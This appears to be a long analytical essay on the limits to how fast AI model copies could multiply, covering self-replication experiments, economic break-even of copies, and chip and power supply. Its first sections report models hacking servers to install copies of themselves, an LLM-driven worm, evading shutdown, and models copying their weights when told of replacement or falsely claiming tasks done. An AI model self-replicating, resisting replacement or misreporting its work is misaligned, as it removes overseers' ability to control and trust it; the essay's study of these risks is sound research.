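Sending Kimi K2.6 takes about 470 times as long as Slammer took to double, but less than twice as long as Code Red took. Transfer time alone would therefore not stop a large model from spreading about as fast as some successful worms. The shortage of suitable computers is a stronger limit. If all the world's H100-equivalents were actual H100s in eight-GPU servers, there would be only 2 million such servers. These servers are expensive, and most belong to companies with strong reason to watch for unauthorized use.

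An expert quoted by Live Science pointed out that the transfer itself might also reveal the copy. At their peak, all the copies of the Slammer worm together sent about 22 gigabytes per second across the internet. Sending one copy of Kimi K2.6 would require as much data as they sent in about 23 seconds at that rate.

AI could also make worms harder to stop. An ordinary worm relies on flaws that its author chose in advance, so patching those flaws stops it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each computer, and ran it on a test network of Linux, Windows and smart-home devices. Some of the computers it took over ran the model for it. In biological terms, such a worm has a wider range of hosts, so its maximum population is larger, even if each copy takes longer to make than a copy of Slammer.

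### Whether models can copy themselves

Researchers at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two downloadable models could make working copies of themselves. A 70-billion-parameter model from Meta succeeded in 50 percent of trials, and a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba succeeded in 90 percent. In a follow-up, a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 70 percent of trials, and a 14-billion-parameter model could also copy itself. The researchers had given the models access to the computer where the copy would run, so the tests did not show that models could find one on their own.

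Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards can hold. Gadget Review was therefore optimistic in saying that the first two models run on graphics cards that many enthusiasts already own.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a wider range of skills with *RepliBench*, which divides independent replication into obtaining the weights, installing them on new computers, getting money or computing capacity, and staying in operation without coming back under human control. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, but in only nine when AISI used the hardest version of each task. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks and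 other financial firms require, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

None of the models could do everything that AISI considers necessary, and AISI cautions that even a model that passed every task might fail to combine them. AISI's results may understate some abilities, because models sometimes refused a task or falsely claimed to have finished it.

In 2026 the research organization Palisade told models to break into a server and install a working copy of themselves there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts on a single A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters needed two H100s and succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts.

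The success rates exclude attempts in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times.

Newer models were much better at the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead.

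In another test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 one instruction and then left it alone. It copied itself from Canada to the United States, and the new copies spread to Finland and then India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy had kept making more at that rate, the population could have doubled about every hour. However, the researchers had set up each server with an easily exploited flaw, no defenses and a suitable chip, which most computers on the internet lack.

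Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models on cheaper hardware, such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They warned that small models might be only months from being able to spread across such devices, with a doubling time of days. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps separately, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

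A larger Chinese model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that it reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), and they call the results an upper bound.

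Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments do not show self-replication because the model in control ran on other hardware. This gap is serious because the copies depend on a larger computer elsewhere until a model small enough to run on the devices can also do the spreading. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, but that forecast assumes the models keep improving at their past rate.

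There is less evidence about what models would do unasked. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running, and another in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning they would be replaced.

### How much hardware escaped copies could use

In 2024, METR described a danger it called *rogue replication*. As Air and colleagues summarize it, AI agents would acquire resources for themselves and avoid being shut down. Such a population would need only a little hardware that nobody managed to take back in order to survive, but much more to compete with a large company.

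OpenAI's reported spending gives a rough idea of what that hardware would cost to rent. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about $15,000 a year for each. At this price, $100 million a year would rent about 6,700 H100-equivalents, enough to run up to 140,000 instances of Kimi K2.6 with inputs of 25,000 tokens. A smaller customer would probably pay more and run the model less efficiently.

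Those 140,000 instances would use only 0.04 percent of the world's AI capacity. Using 1 percent would cost escaped copies about $2.4 billion a year, and they would still have less than a tenth of OpenAI's capacity. They would also have to get past checks on who was renting the chips. Cloud companies and chip makers could tighten those checks if rogue copies became a problem, so keeping a large share of the supply would probably be harder than getting started.

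Household devices are easier to break into but much less powerful. Anthropic's researchers connected 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Saxton reports that the model wrote 0.39 tokens per second. At this speed, it would take three days to write 100,000 tokens, the low end of what GPT-5 uses on an hour-long software task. One GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 generates text as fast as about 15 million of these boxes would.

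A smaller model would run faster but make more mistakes. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

A slowly growing population could still be hard to remove. Zhou and Freeman point out that copies spread across household devices have no central point that anyone could shut off, and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay". If the population doubled every three days, it would take about two months to go from one device to a million. Device makers and internet providers would have weeks to act, whereas Slammer filled its available hosts before anyone could respond. If they cleaned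 or disconnected half of the infected devices every three days, the population would stop growing.

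## Whether an extra copy earns its running cost

A bacterium divides when it has enough food, but an AI copy runs only while whoever controls the chips expects its work to be worth more than anything else the chips could do, such as serving another customer or training a new model. The world's hardware limits how many copies can run, and the value of their work determines how much of that hardware they get.

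### The break-even condition

Running one more copy pays if

value of its work per hour > cost of its hardware and electricity per hour

The rent for the chips is a good measure of this cost because it covers both hardware and electricity, and because it is the income that owners give up when they use the chips themselves. In late November 2026, SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, was asking $10 to $12 per hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in its smaller clusters, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At $11, a rack of 72 chips costs about $790 per hour. The table divides this among the instances of Kimi K2.6 that one rack can run, and uses an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

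| Input (tokens) | Instances per rack | Rent per instance per hour | Electricity per instance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 11,000 | 7 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 25,000 | 3,600 | 22 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 128,000 | 300 | $2.64 | 4.5 cents |

These figures are for a rack that is always full. If it is two-thirds empty, each instance costs three times as much.

Electricity makes up less than 2 percent of the rent. If AI work loses value, the owner of a rack will still keep it switched on as long as the copies earn more than their electricity and upkeep, which probably cost a cent or two per hour in the middle row. But nobody will buy a new rack without expecting the copies to earn back the price of the chips. If demand fell, the population of copies would therefore stop growing long before it shrank.

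Copies running on stolen hardware don't have to meet this condition, because the owner pays for them. They last until somebody notices.

### Copying until wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what would happen if workers were cheap to copy. He imagined "uploads", computer simulations of particular people's brains that can do the same work as the originals. One upload is a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more lawyers like her exist. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the money for its own computer brain and body. If the copy could repay the loan from its wages and still find life worth living, she might well agree to be copied.

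The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall until they are close to the lowest that any capable upload will accept. A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

In Hanson's account, the number of uploads can grow as fast as factories can build brains and bodies, lenders can finance them, and the economy can absorb them. Growth stops when wages fall so low that uploads decide copies are not worth making, or when wages only just cover what a worker needs to stay productive. Hanson expects competition to push wages toward this minimum, because the uploads most willing to accept low pay make the most copies. He also expects uploads that copy themselves regardless of earnings to be more numerous at first, but to end up with less wealth and fewer copies than those that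 invest carefully.

Today's AI models do not negotiate over pay, so their owners can accept any price that covers the hardware. Hanson later reached a similar result for uploads. According to Econlib's summary, competition lowers uploads' wages to nearly the full cost of the computers that run them.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard model of economic growth:

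Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Labor includes both people and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Investors start building machine workers when an extra worker adds as much to output per year as the necessary computer has to earn:

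value added by one more worker = P × (i + d)

To be worth buying, a computer must earn enough each year to cover the interest on its price and the fall in computer prices. The falling price counts as a cost because the buyer could have waited and paid less. If prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuously compounded rate of about 35 percent a year. With an interest rate of, say, 10 percent, a computer must earn about 45 percent of its price per year.

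While computers are too expensive to meet this condition, human wages rise along with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, wages fall as fast as computer prices do. With values Hanson considers conservative, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. His figures imply that the machine workforce would double about every ten months. People could still grow richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, including the machines.

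The model assumes that investors receive new machines as soon as they pay for them. The ten-month figure therefore assumes that factories can always keep up with demand, so it is an optimistic estimate of how fast the workforce would grow and a better guide to how much hardware people would want to buy.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) extends the argument to digital minds of any kind. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to build hardware rapidly as long as its output pays for its manufacture, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Wages would then fall toward the cost of running a machine as natural resources became scarce. Those wages might be too low to support humans or older digital minds, which would do less valuable work on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, under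 economic pressure, those older minds would often be deleted and replaced with newer ones.

### Earnings as food

Hanson's uploads and bacteria in a flask both stop multiplying when the available resources cannot support another one. The replacement of old digital minds also resembles competition among microbes, where a strain that grows better on scarce sugar can displace the others.

Bacteria cannot add sugar to their flask, but AI copies that earn more than they cost can pay for more hardware, so their carrying capacity can rise as they multiply. However, the value of an extra worker tends to fall as the number of workers grows, whereas each new bacterium needs about the same amount of sugar as the last. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that workers need other kinds of capital, such as railroads, which take much longer to expand. If AI workers multiply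 faster than that capital, each additional one contributes less.

The owner of a model may also stop adding copies while another would still earn more than it costs to run. Hanson noted that a family of uploads might limit its own numbers to keep prices high and recover the cost of training, as software companies do. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges for its GPT models is gross margin, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If that guess is right, competition from models that anyone can download should push prices, and the number of copies, closer to Hanson's break-even limit.

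### What an hour of AI work costs

In its October 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce, Epoch AI compared the cost of having an engineer or GPT-5 debug a program. An engineer who takes an hour might earn $50 to $100. GPT-5 would need 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which would cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million.

The cost appears even lower when calculated from the rent on a Blackwell rack. An instance of Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as GPT-5, writes 35 tokens per second, so it needs between 0.8 and 8 hours to produce 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At 22 cents per hour, the job costs between 17 cents and $1.75.

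Neither calculation includes failed attempts or the time people spend checking the work. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each attempt. Two attempts then cost $2 to $20 in tokens and $25 to $50 in the engineer's time. The total is still less than the engineer's pay for doing the job alone, but the saving shrinks to between 10 and 50 percent. Under these assumptions, a more reliable model would help more than a cheaper one.

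Newer models have cost more per token than GPT-5. In spring 2026, a million output tokens cost $12 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, $25 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with $4 with Kimi K2.6. A debugging job that used as many tokens as GPT-5 needed would cost $3 to $30 with GPT-5.5. Prices have since fallen, at least at Anthropic, whose token prices dropped 49 percent between late August and late November 2026, according to Parekh.

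Some employers already spend much more than a few dollars a day. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allowed some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens per day, enough to cover input plus about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That equals three to six hours of an engineer's pay at $50 to $100 per hour. An engineer who used the full allowance would need to get 38 to 75 percent more done in an eight-hour day to justify the expense.

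Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, which would cost about $60 at the prices used in the Apple estimate. These figures show that employers expect the work to be valuable, but they do not measure its actual value.

### When the best systems are too expensive to copy

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines what would happen if developers relied less on training larger models and more on extra computing while a model runs. A model that reasons at length before answering can solve harder problems, but somebody has to pay for that reasoning every time.

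Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a new model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks at once. A developer that expected to run millions of copies could then run only tens of thousands. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. Developers would then have no profits to spend on more chips, and governments and safety researchers could study the systems before they became common.

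In late 2024, running an early version of OpenAI's o3 at its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

If the estimate from the rent calculation were 100 times higher, an hour's debugging would cost between $17 and $175, which ranges from a bargain to well above an engineer's pay. The cost would also vary by task, because an operator can use a thousand times as much computing on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple question.

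Ord's objection applies to the computing a model needs each time somebody uses it. Developers can also use long reasoning to produce training data, then train a model to reach the same answers with less reasoning. To the extent that this works, they pay for the extra computing during training, and each copy stays cheap to run.

Later in 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for evidence in a chart by METR, which measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete half the time. He divided the money available for each task by the time a human would need to do it.

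| Worker | Task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Any length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Most economical length | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near the longest it can do | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Most economical length | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, the longest it can do | $350 |

The models are cheapest on fairly short tasks and become much more expensive near the limit of their ability, where they also fail half the time. Models that could do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, even at the task lengths where they were cheapest. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from the costs of an older one, so their true costs could be several times lower.

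Ord's method probably overstates the other costs too. METR's chart shows the maximum budget for any task, and most tasks need far less. The largest budgets are used on a few very long tasks, and success on these raises the estimate of how long a task the model can complete. Dividing the largest budget by that estimate mixes the price of a four-hour task with the length of a shorter one. Based on METR's token counts and list prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, about 1 percent of what Ord's engineer would charge.

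That figure is biased the other way, because it leaves out failures and GPT-5 may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. But the trend in METR's data also goes against Ord. Across successive models, the cost of successful work near the limit of their ability stayed at around 3 percent of the human cost. If developers had capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks models could do would still have doubled about every three months.

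### How long a high price lasts

A system that is too expensive when it first appears may not stay that way. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5 to 10 times per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 at first would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. The delay before copies become affordable is

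years = log(cost at first ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall)

A system that started at 100 times the cost of a human worker would cost the same as the worker after two to three years. Even if Ord's figure of $350 per hour for o3 was correct, the same ability would cost less than an engineer paid $120 per hour within six to eight months.

Developers cut costs by training small models on the output of larger ones, by teaching models to reason more briefly, and by improving the software and chips that run them. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to answer about 27 percent of the questions on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 used only 5 million to answer about the same share. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

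In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found similarly rapid declines in the largest collection of benchmark prices at the time. They attributed the declines to market forces as well as better hardware and software, and noted that much recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

Costs may not keep falling at this rate. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size cannot be good general agents, no matter how developers train them. Small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the cost of a given level of practical ability may be falling more slowly than the cost of a given benchmark score.

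Many customers also want the newest abilities, which stay expensive. The management writer Michael Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares this to the pricing of cars by model year. Ord's objection therefore fits the first year or two of a new ability better than later years. During that time, the system's owner may be able to afford copies for only the most valuable work.

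### The shortage of 2026

Cheaper AI work attracts more customers, and in early 2026 use was growing faster than hardware capacity. Epoch AI found in May that token processing was growing about tenfold per year, both at Google and across all providers. The world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold per year. If both trends continued, the ratio of use to capacity would almost triple every year.

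Epoch AI considers the tenfold figure a rough guide to demand, because prices changed over the period and the counts combine large and small models. Token use cannot grow faster than hardware for long unless each token needs less computing, so some of the increase probably came from smaller and more efficient models.

A second estimate started with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47 percent of whom used AI daily. If these daily users all used it as heavily as Meta's employees or Apple's best-funded engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could easily meet that demand if inputs were short, but with very long inputs they could generate only an eighth of the higher figure. By this estimate, a shortage would affect long agent tasks first.

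Providers mostly kept their subscription prices steady but limited use. Anthropic reduced quotas at busy times and rewarded customers for working at other times. OpenAI removed a five-hour usage cap over the summer, then restored it for some ChatGPT subscribers in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a critical blog post based largely on users' complaints.

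Usage limits were still common in November. In a survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by its analyst Nick Patience, 62 percent of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. The survey counted plan allowances as well as capacity shortages, and a provider might set an allowance even if it had chips to spare.

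Prices below cost can also create demand from customers who would not pay the full cost. Investors are then paying for some of the copies, which may disappear when the subsidy ends. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) warned in March that AI companies were attracting users with prices that would rise as the companies prepared to go public. Anthropic did go public in November, but after months of price cuts.

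By then the chip market had begun to loosen. Parekh reports that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from about $15 per hour, and that an index of Nvidia B300 rents had fallen 24 percent since mid-October. B200 rents were also below their peak but still 48 percent higher than in late August. Some AI startups were trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

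A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), says that SemiAnalysis attributed the first month-on-month fall in the price of Nvidia's top GPUs to new supply, not weaker demand. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, replied that rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips and still rising for large, well-connected ones. Musk has an interest in high rents, but SpaceX was also looking for chips to rent. It wanted to run its Grok models on other companies' hardware so that it could train on all the Colossus 2 capacity it had not leased out.

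Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, even though many of its customers were running into limits. The cost of running each copy is a likely reason. SpaceX was offering those chips to new tenants at about $5 per hour, less than half the price of a Blackwell chip. But an H200 ran only 1.4 agents at once in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, compared with 57.5 on a GB300. At these rents, an agent costs about $3.60 per hour on the H200 and 20 cents on the GB300, though tuning may explain part of the gap. An agent whose work is worth $1 per hour would therefore be profitable only on the GB300.

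## How fast the supply of chips and power grows

Once every working chip is busy, operators can still run more copies on the hardware they have, but any large increase has to wait for new chips and the power to run them. New chips pass through suppliers on three continents, and the slowest supplier limits how fast they can be made.

### From wafer to working rack

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), all but Huawei send their designs to the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the circuits onto *wafers*, thin discs of silicon, with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to draw features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these 165-ton machines. TSMC then cuts each wafer into *logic dies*, the parts that do the arithmetic.

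Each logic die needs fast memory right beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks. A photograph in *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), shows an H100 with six stacks around its logic die, though most versions use only five. TSMC mounts the die and the stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This step is called *advanced packaging*, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

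Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and racks. The owner then needs a building with cooling and a connection to the electricity grid.

Epoch AI has estimated how long before shipment each part of a chip must be ready. The last three rows of the table give typical ranges for construction times, which vary widely from site to site.

| Stage | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Logic dies | About 16 weeks before the chip ships |
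| High-bandwidth memory | At least 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Advanced packaging | About 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Delivery and installation | 3 to 6 months after the sale |
| Data-center building | 1 to 2 years |
| Grid connection | 1 year to several years |
| New chip or memory factory | 2 to 4 years |

A chip therefore goes into use about seven to ten months after TSMC makes its logic die, if the factories have room for the order and the data center has power. When the factories are full, the wait depends on the figure in the last row of the table.

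Money can shorten some of these times. Elon Musk's company xAI set up the first part of its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days by using a disused factory and bringing in gas turbines. According to Epoch AI, the site had computing capacity equal to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. But xAI was buying chips from existing factories, and no buyer has been able to get a new chip factory built in four months.

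### Which part was scarcest

From late 2024 to early 2025, the shortage was in chip packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in those months. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from about 14,500 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The four companies' share then fell to 80 to 85 percent.

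Memory became the tightest limit during 2025 and remained so in 2026. Newer chips need much more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on an H100. Nvidia used about 45 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in early 2024 and more than 75 percent at the end of 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML lithography machines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

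The shortage also raised the cost of making a chip. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Makers of phones, cars and game consoles paid more for memory too, because they buy it from the same three companies.

Logic dies were easier to get, because AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. Phones and personal computers used much of the rest, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those devices instead of waiting for a new factory. But even if AI chips took every advanced wafer, their production could rise only about eightfold, or three doublings. Better chip designs would get more computing power from the same wafers, but Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to the same production process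 as other companies' most advanced products.

The history of these shortages suggests that no single resource sets the carrying capacity for AI copies. In a flask of bacteria, adding sugar increases growth only until another nutrient runs out. In 2025, TSMC's extra packaging lines likewise let chip production grow until memory supply limited it.

### Growth of the world total

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October it reported growth by a factor of 2.5 per year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

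The January and October figures differ mainly because their trends cover different years. The earlier trend includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the later one leaves that year out. The January figure also describes total capacity, while the October figure describes newly sold capacity. This difference matters less because Epoch AI fitted the January trend to quarterly sales as well, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

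In the sales data behind the January estimate, Epoch AI's combined figures for Nvidia and Google rise from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips account for almost nine tenths of the increase. The data for Google's 2022 quarter are incomplete, so the true growth was probably a little lower.

Sales and totals can still grow at different speeds for a while. If no chips retire, the total grows at this rate:

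growth rate of the total = sales per year ÷ total already sold

When chip sales grow at a constant rate for many years, the cumulative total ends up growing at the same rate. After a slowdown like the one in 2024, the total keeps growing faster than sales because most of the earlier chips were sold when annual sales were tiny.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the total in Epoch AI's database as of January 8, 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If the total sold grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 during 2026, it will reach 50 million to 66 million by the end of the year.

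One large supplier has kept pace. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. That is a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs.

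Growth may also be slowing again. Epoch AI sees some sign of this in sales since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could be a pause while buyers wait for the next generation of hardware, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

### Why chip counts mislead

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's arithmetic speed, but the speed of an agent working with a long text often depends more on memory. Two chips with the same arithmetic speed may therefore run very different numbers of agents.

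To account for this, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also counts memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) explains that the index estimates how much of a fixed agent workload each kind of chip can handle. The unit is one GB300:

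index of a chip = work the chip can handle ÷ work a GB300 can handle

Multiplying each chip's index by the number of chips sold and adding up the results gives the world's capacity to run agents.

By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it can do only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Suppose a company owns 100 H100s and buys 40 GB300s:

| | 100 H100s | After adding 40 GB300s | Growth |
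|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Agent capacity (GB300-equivalents) | 4 | 44 | 11 times |

The company's H100-equivalents have doubled, but it can run 11 times as many agents. This effect is weaker worldwide, because buyers had already installed many Blackwell chips and other designers' chips improved by different amounts. Li's figures for growth over a year are 4.6-fold for agent capacity, a doubling time of about five and a half months, and 2.6-fold for arithmetic, a doubling time of nearly nine months.

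Part of the gain comes from linking more chips together. Nexithon Technologies reports that each chip in a GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the agent capacity of a B300 in an ordinary server, though both use the same silicon. The rack links 72 chips, compared with eight in the server. If each group holds one copy of Kimi K2.6, every chip in the server reads about 63 gigabytes of weights at each step, while every chip in the rack reads only about 7. This leaves the rack's chips more time to read the caches of additional instances.

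A direct test gave a result close to the index's 25-fold gap. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that, in the Artificial Analysis benchmark of agent work, the GB300 was 20 times as fast as Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

The index still depends on the workload. A small model that answers short questions would gain less from the new hardware than a large model working as an agent. The required speed also matters. In a November 2026 test of Nvidia's Rubin hardware by the industry body MLCommons, the system generated about 49,000 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once. Each user got only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, the system generated about 800 tokens per second, or 160 per user.

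Agent capacity can also grow without new chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a single server with eight B300 chips. When they gave the server a large shared store for its KV caches, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip. Without the store, the server spent 60 percent of its prefill work on text it had already processed. WEKA sells such storage and so had a reason to choose a favorable test, but earlier tests of caching also found large savings.

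Eliminating wasted work raises the carrying capacity only once, whereas each new chip raises it further.

### What the hardware costs

Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held the record for size before SpaceX's Colossus 2 overtook it. Epoch AI estimates that it has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, a power supply of 1.1 gigawatts, and a cost of $35 billion:

$35 billion ÷ 1.1 gigawatts ≈ $32 billion per gigawatt

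$35 billion ÷ 700,000 ≈ $50,000 per H100-equivalent

If the chips ran Kimi K2.6 as efficiently as Nvidia's Blackwell racks do, each H100-equivalent would support about 21 instances with inputs of 25,000 tokens. Each additional instance would then need about $2,400 worth of chips and buildings.

Epoch AI found that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought 49 percent more AI computing each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent). The increase was only about 6 percent per year until mid-2024, then rose to around 100 percent per year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

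Computing capacity has grown faster than its price has fallen, so buyers have spent more every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing fourfold per year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. At that rate, Anthropic's annual spending would exceed the world's current annual output in less than six years, so this growth has to slow well before then.

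Much of the money comes from a few large companies, and they are running out of their own cash to invest. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need lenders or shareholders to pay for part of any further growth.

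### Electricity

OpenAI says its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. That is a 9.5-fold increase, or a doubling every seven and a half months. Dividing the 2025 capacity by Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips at the end of that year gives about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. New Carlisle needs about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If those two figures are typical, the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents need between 17 and 25 gigawatts. This is consistent with Epoch AI's description of AI power capacity as tens of gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand.

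The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, covers data centers of every kind. It estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects about 1,000 in 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives their average power:

485 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 gigawatts

1,000 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114 gigawatts

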